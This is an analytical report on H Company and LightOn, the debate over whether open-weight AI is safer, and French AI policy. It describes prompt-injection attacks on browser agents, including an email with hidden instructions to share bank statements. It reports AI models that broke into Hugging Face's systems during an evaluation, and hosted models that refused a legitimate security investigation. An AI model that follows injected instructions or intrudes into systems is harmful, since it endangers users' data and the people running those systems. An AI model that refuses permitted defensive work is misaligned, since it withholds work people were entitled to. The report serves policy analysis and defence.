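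This is a sensible way to spend limited money, since training a large general model costs far more than adapting one. But H would fall behind if Alibaba stopped publishing good models, and it cannot fully check what went into the ones it has because Alibaba does not publish Qwen's training data.

H can train models from scratch on a small scale. In September 2026 it released NeoMME, two models of about 260 million and 800 million parameters that help software search documents. H trained them on 524 billion tokens, using at most 32 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Le Fil IA's *H Company dévoile NeoMME, une famille d'encodeurs multimodaux à tour unique* (2026). The larger has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the biggest Holo3 model, and neither can operate a computer.

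H Company is more independent in hosting. It runs its own models for customers online and, by default, does not store their prompts or the responses. Both Holo4 models have open weights, so customers can also run them on their own machines. *Holo3.1* (2026) had already introduced versions for this purpose, one of which runs on a recent Mac with 36 gigabytes of memory. The larger Holo3 is available only through H Company.

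H also offers its agents on Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026 with its first data centres in Brandenburg, according to heise online's *AWS Sovereign Cloud*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that the cloud's parent company is in the EU, three German subsidiaries operate it, and its staff live in the EU. This makes it harder for anyone in the United States to reach the data or interrupt the service. But Amazon still owns the cloud, and lawyers disagree about whether an American court could compel Amazon to obtain data from it.

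### H's safeguards

An agent that can click buttons in a browser can also make payments, delete data and send messages. H Company names prompt injection as the biggest risk in *Guidelines for safe HoloTab use*, written for users of its browser extension. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. H gives the example of an email with invisible instructions to fetch and share the user's bank statements.

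H's main safeguard is to leave certain decisions to a person. The agent stops before placing an order, according to Boero (2026), in *Le Français H Company laisse son IA prendre la main sur l'écran*, an interview with Cloix. It is therefore not one of the fully autonomous agents that researchers at Hugging Face have argued nobody should build. According to H Company's *H Platform*, customers can also limit what the agent may do through the permissions on their own systems, and can replay each session action by action. Replays help a customer find out what went wrong, but only afterwards. The approval step protects against a bad purchase, but it does not stop the agent from copying a confidential file into a web form unless the agent treats that as needing approval.

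H does not appear to have published any test of how often prompt injection succeeds against its agents. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that such attacks on its own browser agent worked in 23.6% of test cases without safeguards and 11.2% with them. H holds SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 security certifications, but these cover how a company protects its systems and data, not how an agent behaves when someone tries to deceive it.

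### LightOn: from optical chips to document search

LightOn began in 2016 as a hardware company whose four founders wanted to compute with light. Their processor used tiny mirrors to write data onto a laser beam, sent the beam through a material that scattered it, and recorded the resulting pattern with a camera. The scattering multiplied the data by a very large matrix of random numbers in a single pass, using little energy. But the material fixed those numbers, and training a neural network requires adjustable ones, so the device could assist ordinary chips but not replace them.

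In 2021 LightOn installed one of its processors in the Jean Zay supercomputer and released PAGnol, a language model for French. It then dropped the hardware and concentrated on language models. Its researchers helped the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi build Falcon, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2023.

LightOn's main product is now Paradigm, a platform that answers questions using an organisation's own documents. Customers can install it on their own servers, so that contracts or medical files stay in-house. Paradigm converts documents into text, searches them for passages relevant to a question, and gives those passages to a language model, which writes the answer. LightOn does its most original research on the conversion and search steps.

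Most search models of this kind condense each passage into one vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This is fast, but a single vector can lose details such as a part number. LightOn favours "late interaction" models, which keep a vector for every token. To score a document *d* against a question *q*, the model compares each token of the question with every token of the document, keeps the best match, and adds up the results:

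score(*q*, *d*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)

Here *q*ᵢ is the vector of the question's *i*-th token, *d*ⱼ is the vector of the document's *j*-th token, and the dot measures how similar they are. A rare term in the question can therefore be matched to its exact counterpart in the document, but this requires a much larger index. LightOn's GTE-ModernColBERT works this way. LightOn built it on Alibaba's search-adapted version of ModernBERT, a text model that LightOn and the American lab Answer.AI released in December 2024.

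LightOnOCR-2, released in January 2026, is a single model with 1 billion parameters that turns images of pages into text. Older systems pass a page through separate programs that find the columns, recognise the letters and rebuild the tables, so an error in one step carries into the next. The part of LightOnOCR-2 that processes the image comes from a Mistral model, and the part that writes the text comes from Qwen. LightOn trained it on transcriptions by a much larger Qwen model, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that software can check. This last stage raised accuracy and made the model less likely to get stuck repeating a phrase.

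*LightOnOCR* (2026) reports that the model scored 83.2 on OlmOCR-Bench, with a margin of error of 0.9, and beat all the other systems in the comparison, including much larger ones. The benchmark runs about 7,000 pass-or-fail checks on 1,403 PDF pages. The checks test, for example, whether a sentence is present, two paragraphs are in the right order, or a table cell sits under the right heading. Models also gain points for leaving out headers and footers. LightOn trained its model to keep them and lost points as a result, though a law firm or hospital may well want the reference number at the top of a page.

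### LightOn's finances

Good technology has not yet brought LightOn many sales. The company floated on Euronext Growth, the Paris exchange's market for smaller firms, in November 2024 at €10.35 a share. LightOn's *FY 2025 Results* (2026) gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €1.13 million | €1.74 million |
| Net loss | €4.8 million | €7.4 million |
| Cash at year end | €12.1 million | €3.9 million |
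| Average number of employees | 34 | 52 |

LightOn's revenue rose by 54%, but from a very low base. The company blamed long sales cycles and a shortage of chips. Some customers wanted to run Paradigm on their own servers but were still waiting for the equipment, which delayed their contracts. A product that keeps data on customers' own servers can therefore depend more on chip deliveries than one rented from a large cloud company that already has the chips.

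In April 2026 a group of European investors led by Vester Finance paid LightOn €2.76 million for bonds that they can convert into shares. They agreed to pay another €0.92 million by early 2027 if trading in LightOn's shares is active enough. The conversion price falls with the share price. LightOn (2026) calculated that at €4.81, the closing price on 9 April, full conversion would shrink a 1% stake to 0.91%. At €2 a share, full conversion would shrink it to about 0.81%.

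LightOn said that the bonds would fund it until the end of 2027 and that it aimed to become profitable at the end of 2026. Both depend on a sharp improvement in its finances. Its net cash fell by €8.1 million in 2025, and its remaining cash at the end of that year plus the full proceeds of the bonds total only about €7.5 million. Revenue was €1.1 million in the first half of 2026, while staff and other operating costs had averaged about €6 million per half-year in 2025, so LightOn would need to cut costs deeply or sell far more to break even. In July 2026 a new chief executive took over from Igor Carron, the co-founder who had led the company through its flotation.

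### The two companies layer by layer

| Layer | H Company | LightOn |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mainly Alibaba's Qwen (China); Nvidia's Nemotron for one model | Qwen and Mistral for LightOnOCR-2; ModernBERT, which LightOn co-developed, for search |
| Hosting and data | H's own service, Amazon's European cloud or the customer's machines | The customer's own servers or a cloud |
| Chips | Mainly Nvidia (United States) | Mainly Nvidia (United States) |
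| Capital | Accel and Amazon (United States), with French investors | Shareholders on the Paris exchange and European bondholders |
| Applicable law | French and EU law; American law may reach data on Amazon's cloud | French and EU law; for data in a cloud, also the law that binds its owner |

LightOn has the better claim to sovereignty, mainly because of its capital and its focus on customers' own servers. H can come close in hosting if customers run the open Holo models themselves, but not if they choose Amazon's cloud. The Chinese base models seem the most politically awkward dependency, but they are the least urgent because nobody can switch off weights a company has already downloaded. Chips are harder to replace, and both companies get them from the United States.

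LightOn's customers also face the risk, unrelated to foreign powers, that the company could run out of money. Customers would still have their documents safe on their own servers, but they would lose the updates and support that Paradigm needs. LightOnOCR-2 would remain available because its weights are open.

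## Does openness make AI safer? The labs' argument and their influence on French policy

H Company and LightOn built products on open-weight models that neither could have afforded to train from scratch. Hugging Face and Yann LeCun go further and argue that publishing AI also makes it safer. They say that outsiders find faults the developer missed, that defenders need models as strong as those attackers use, that secrecy concentrates power in a few companies, and that people exaggerate the danger of current models. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and one can accept some and reject others.

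Both sides of the debate have money at stake. Hugging Face's business depends on people using open models, and LeCun's AMI Labs has promised to work in the open. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies they criticise most, mainly sell access to closed models.

### Finding and fixing faults

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave access only to selected organisations. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) responded by arguing for openness. When software has a flaw, someone must detect it, verify it, coordinate a response and get a patch to every user. Many people can work on each step if the code is open, whereas only the vendor can fix closed code. Hiding the code also protects it less than before, because AI can help attackers work out what a program does without its source.

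Ordinary software provides good evidence for this. *Europe and Open Source AI* (Baker, 2026) gives the example of the Firefox browser, whose developers tracked bugs in public and paid outsiders to report flaws. But open code does not guarantee that anyone will look at it. The Heartbleed bug was in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source security library, for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

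The argument is weaker for models than for ordinary software. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but fixing a fault in a model's billions of weights usually means training the model further. Nobody can recall the old version once it has been released. If Moshi turned out to reproduce a real person's voice, Kyutai could publish a corrected model but not delete the copies people had already downloaded. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, warns that simply applying the usual arguments for open-source software to advanced AI could undermine the specialised rules such models need.

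Outside researchers learn things from open weights that they could not learn through a hosted service, as the Meta team did when it taught Moshi to reason. Hugging Face also makes the good point that human oversight of agents is "only meaningful if the human can see into the loop", which requires readable records of what the agent did and why. A company can get many of these records by running a closed model inside open software, so this is a better argument for open tools than for open weights.

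### Defenders and attackers

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Turing Post that good security means empowering more defenders than attackers and making attacks cost more than defence. He argued that restricting a powerful model to a few companies leaves everyone else unprepared if the model leaks or a hostile group builds its own.

Attackers also gain from an open release, and they can remove the model's safeguards. The developer of a hosted model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that removing safeguards takes little skill or money, and that thousands of models altered this way are available on Hugging Face. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI had delayed for extra safety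 tests. Delangue had told TIME that Hugging Face could enforce community standards to stop harmful models from spreading, but the company can remove models only from its own site, not copies stored elsewhere.

Defenders of openness reply that attackers can also trick hosted models or use the open ones that already exist. How much each new release adds to this existing risk depends on the type of attack. In cybersecurity, a model that finds a flaw can also help to fix it, and a patch can reach millions of machines within days. Biology has no equivalent, because vaccines take months to develop and produce. When Turing Post asked Delangue about bioweapons and deepfakes, he talked about cybersecurity, where his argument is strongest.

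The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned in Fortune (2026) that China's open models could eventually be more dangerous than Mythos, because anyone can download and modify them. He estimated that the leading Chinese models were about six months behind the American ones. If that is right, keeping a model like Mythos closed helps defenders temporarily, by giving them roughly six months to fix the flaws it finds.

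### Concentration of power

LeCun's main argument for openness is political. In a 2026 speech at UN Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that AI assistants would soon supply most of the information people receive. Every assistant is biased, so he considers it dangerous for democracy and culture if a handful of American and Chinese companies own them all. He argued that people need a choice of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press.

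Events that June supported his argument. The US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models on national-security grounds, days after the European Commission announced a strategy to promote open-source technology. The suspension lasted only weeks, but Baker points out that it showed decisions made outside Europe can cut off Europe's access. At the VivaTech fair in Paris, LeCun summed up his position as "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026).

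Open weights reduce this dependence but don't end it. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, so the Centre for Future Generations argues that adopting them uncritically replaces one dependency with another. The new dependency is milder because nobody can switch off a downloaded copy of a model, such as the Qwen models that H and LightOn use. But Nvidia is about to own the platform that hosts these models.

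LeCun's solution is Project Tapestry, an effort to train a shared model across many countries. Each partner would train the model on its own computers with its own data, and would share the parameters but not the data. Partners could then adapt the model to their languages and needs. LeCun thinks the result could outperform closed models. The project held its first workshop in Paris in May 2026. It will have to persuade its partners to contribute enough computing power to compete with companies that spend billions.

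### Are the dangers exaggerated?

In the same speech, LeCun called the dangers of AI "very widely overstated" and compared limiting access to it with restricting the printing press. In late 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI. According to The Decoder, LeCun then accused the company of using questionable studies to frighten politicians into rules that would shut out open models. Delangue also complains of "fear-based marketing". He points out that people once described OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release, and now laugh about it.

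LeCun defends his view by saying that language models mostly store and repeat knowledge, and that they can invent things only in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. But breaking into computers is largely a programming task, and an attacker can quickly see whether an attempt has worked. LeCun's exception therefore covers one of the main dangers he dismisses. His argument is more convincing for biology, where testing an idea usually requires a laboratory.

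The GPT-2 episode shows that developers sometimes raise false alarms, but it is weak evidence about far stronger models. Baker cites better evidence from the NTIA, an American government agency that studied open weights and found too little proof of added risk to justify restricting them. That finding dates from 2024, however, and the agency also advised the government to keep monitoring the risk.

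According to Telecomlive, LeCun dismissed the alarm over Mythos as "drama" in reply to a security company, Aisle, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis. If Aisle is right, restricting Mythos achieves less than Anthropic hoped, and attackers can already do much of this work with cheap models.

### The July 2026 intrusion

From 9 to 13 July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that the models were its own and said it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

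Hugging Face used its own AI agents to investigate the attack. They analysed a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, rather than the usual days, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the team first tried Anthropic's hosted models Opus and Fable, but these refused much of the work. The models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the passwords and keys it referenced, inside the company.

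Delangue said the incident proved that AI safety "will be solved in the open". His co-founder Thomas Wolf repeated his view that unrestricted open-weight models are vital for cyberdefence, The Stack reported. In its own, more careful account, the company advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, and adds that the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

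The evidence supports the careful version of the argument. A defender may urgently need a model that no provider can block, and in this case an open-weight model met that need. The investigation does not show that releasing weights makes attacks rarer or less harmful overall, because attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. It also does not show that developers should release their most capable models, since a less capable one was good enough.

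The incident supports the case for outside scrutiny. According to Reuters, as cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), OpenAI did not realise what its models had done until Hugging Face published its account. But a company can disclose incidents promptly without releasing any weights. The intrusion also counts against the claim that the dangers are exaggerated. The models responsible were closed, and their developer had chosen to reduce their safeguards. If a developer released the weights of an equally capable model, anyone who downloaded them could reduce its safeguards too.

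### Would vetted access be enough?

Providers could instead give trusted defenders access to hosted models with fewer restrictions. This would have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals if the company had obtained approval beforehand. ORF Middle East, a think tank, objects that only a few hundred organisations have such access to the most capable American models, and that nobody can predict who will be attacked next. A fast approval process for emergencies would help smaller victims such as hospitals and town halls, but they would still have to send sensitive data to the provider, and a government could still suspend access, as the United States did in June.

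Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers could release the weights of some advanced models only to verified users, for approved purposes. These users could run the model privately and without refusals, as Hugging Face needed to do in July. The main risk is that a user might leak the weights, which becomes more likely as more users get access. Vetted access could therefore meet much of the need, but only for organisations that prepare in advance or get approval quickly, while others would still have to fall back on open models.

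After the attack, Delangue himself asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for defenders and the publication of full details for others to study, rather than for open weights.

### Autonomous agents

The French labs disagree about how much freedom AI agents should have. Four Hugging Face researchers took the most restrictive position in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which divides AI systems into five levels.

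| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces an output that does not affect what the program does next | Everything the program does |
| Router | Chooses between paths that a programmer has written | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Chooses a tool and what to enter into it | Which tools exist and what they do |
| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and when to stop | Which tools exist |
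| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing, if the code can exceed the limits people set |

The researchers argue that the risks grow as people give AI agents more control. An early mistake can affect every later step, and actions that are safe on their own can cause harm together. Someone who hijacks an agent gains whatever access its user gave it. The researchers cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people found the error by checking other warning systems. They find many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and "no clear benefit".

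That last judgement is now hard to defend if it applies to every agent that writes and runs code, because programmers use such agents every day. The researchers' fuller definition covers only agents that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". This is easier to defend, but it means an agent's safety depends on how well the constraints work.

H Company, which sells agents, falls in between. Its browser agent asks for approval before placing an order, but Holo4 can write and run code, which could put it at the top level unless the customer restricts what the code may do. Because Holo4's weights are open, anyone who runs it can also leave out the approval step. Openness and human control can therefore conflict, although Hugging Face supports both.

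Hugging Face is not entirely consistent either. Its smolagents library helps developers build agents that act by writing code, and Delangue has promoted ML Intern, an agent that trains small models and creates datasets. Still, in April 2026 the company itself repeated the advice against nearly full autonomy that four of its employees had given in the paper, and it recommended agents that can take only specified actions and need human approval for some of them.

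### CeSIA's case for independent testing

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a Paris organisation that teaches AI safety and works on AI policy, takes the risks much more seriously than LeCun does. In July 2026, its newsletter *Attachez vos ceintures* called the Hugging Face intrusion a foretaste of far more serious accidents and misuse.

CeSIA compares AI with aviation. European rules require the probability of any failure that could destroy a large aircraft to be below one in a billion per flight hour, and a public agency checks that the manufacturer has met this standard. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks, but does not require an independent evaluation. CeSIA complains that developers assess their own models against limits they set themselves. On 9 July it joined six other European organisations, Bengio and others in asking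 the European Commission to enforce the Act firmly.

This criticism applies to both open and closed models. The newsletter criticizes the lack of independent checks on companies such as OpenAI, and notes that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released no safety evaluation with Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. It does not call for a ban on open weights. CeSIA and Hugging Face could agree that outsiders should examine powerful models. However, open models especially need testing before release. If a test finds a serious danger in a hosted model, the developer can withdraw it, but nobody can remove the copies of an open model already in circulation, so finding a fault after release helps much less. CeSIA has the better argument on this point.

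### Influence on French policy

French policy has often favoured openness in AI, but this alone does not show that the labs shaped it. Labs that sat on official bodies had a chance to be heard, and their submissions show what they wanted. The best evidence of influence would be a change to a legal text that a lab had requested, especially if no one else had been pushing for it.

The commission on AI that the government appointed in September 2023 included LeCun, then at Meta, and Joëlle Barral of Google. Mistral was linked to it through its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised the company. Hugging Face and LightOn had no seat, and Kyutai and H did not yet exist when the commission was appointed. The commission delivered its report, with 25 recommendations, on 13 March 2024, according to SCAI's *Report proposed by the government's AI commission*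 (2024).

Parts of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024) resemble LeCun's arguments. The report says that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity" and treats the concentration of technology in few hands as a systemic risk. It proposes an international fund of €500 million a year, partly for free and open AI services. But it also calls for a world AI organisation to set binding standards, which is closer to CeSIA's views. The commission's members came from companies, universities, a trade union and elsewhere, so nobody can trace a particular sentence to Meta or Google.

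Hugging Face left the clearest record of what it wanted from the AI Act. In July 2023 it published a joint paper with GitHub, Creative Commons and three other organisations. They asked lawmakers to confirm that sharing open-source components on a public site would not by itself subject developers to the Act's obligations, and to make the rules for large models proportionate.

The final Act contains two main exemptions for open-source AI. Article 2(12) excludes open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. Article 53(2) exempts developers of general-purpose models from preparing certain technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence. They must still respect copyright and summarise their training data,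 and the exemption does not cover models that pose a systemic risk.

The dates weaken Hugging Face's claim to the first exemption. The European Parliament had already adopted a version of it in June 2023, a month before the joint paper, but that version did not cover large general-purpose models, then called foundation models. The exemption for those models came later, in the final negotiations. By then France, Germany and Italy were opposing binding rules for them, and Mistral was lobbying hard against such rules. Hugging Face's paper supported a similar outcome, but pressure from the three governments and Mistral is the more likely cause. The companies' influence is still hard to separate because their arguments are similar. franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported that Mensch said in June 2026 that American companies wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up.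 LeCun and Delangue make a similar argument.

The labs were visible at France's AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025) records that Benoît Tabaka, Google France's head of public policy, spoke about the summit to a parliamentary committee beforehand, alongside the president's envoy for the event. Hugging Face and the American software company Salesforce presented a rating of AI models' energy consumption there. The summit also launched Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI whose backers included France and Google. The foundation resembles the fund the commission had proposed, but its leader, Martin Tisné, was a commission member from the non-profit sector.

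The labs' influence is harder to see in the state's safety work. The commission had recommended that France build the capacity to evaluate AI, and in January 2025 the government created INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security. Britain and the United States already had similar institutes. INESIA brings together public bodies, including Inria and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI. None of the labs is a member, and none appears to have announced a joint evaluation with it.

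The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Google and Mistral were on the first list of signatories in August 2025. Meta had refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Hugging Face, Kyutai, H and LightOn were not on the list. Their absence is weak evidence of their attitude to safety, because the code is meant for developers of general-purpose models, and H and LightOn mostly adapt other companies' models.

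On 9 November 2026, France and five other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no common limits on risk. Google and Meta both have AI labs in Paris, but neither signed, according to The Next Web.
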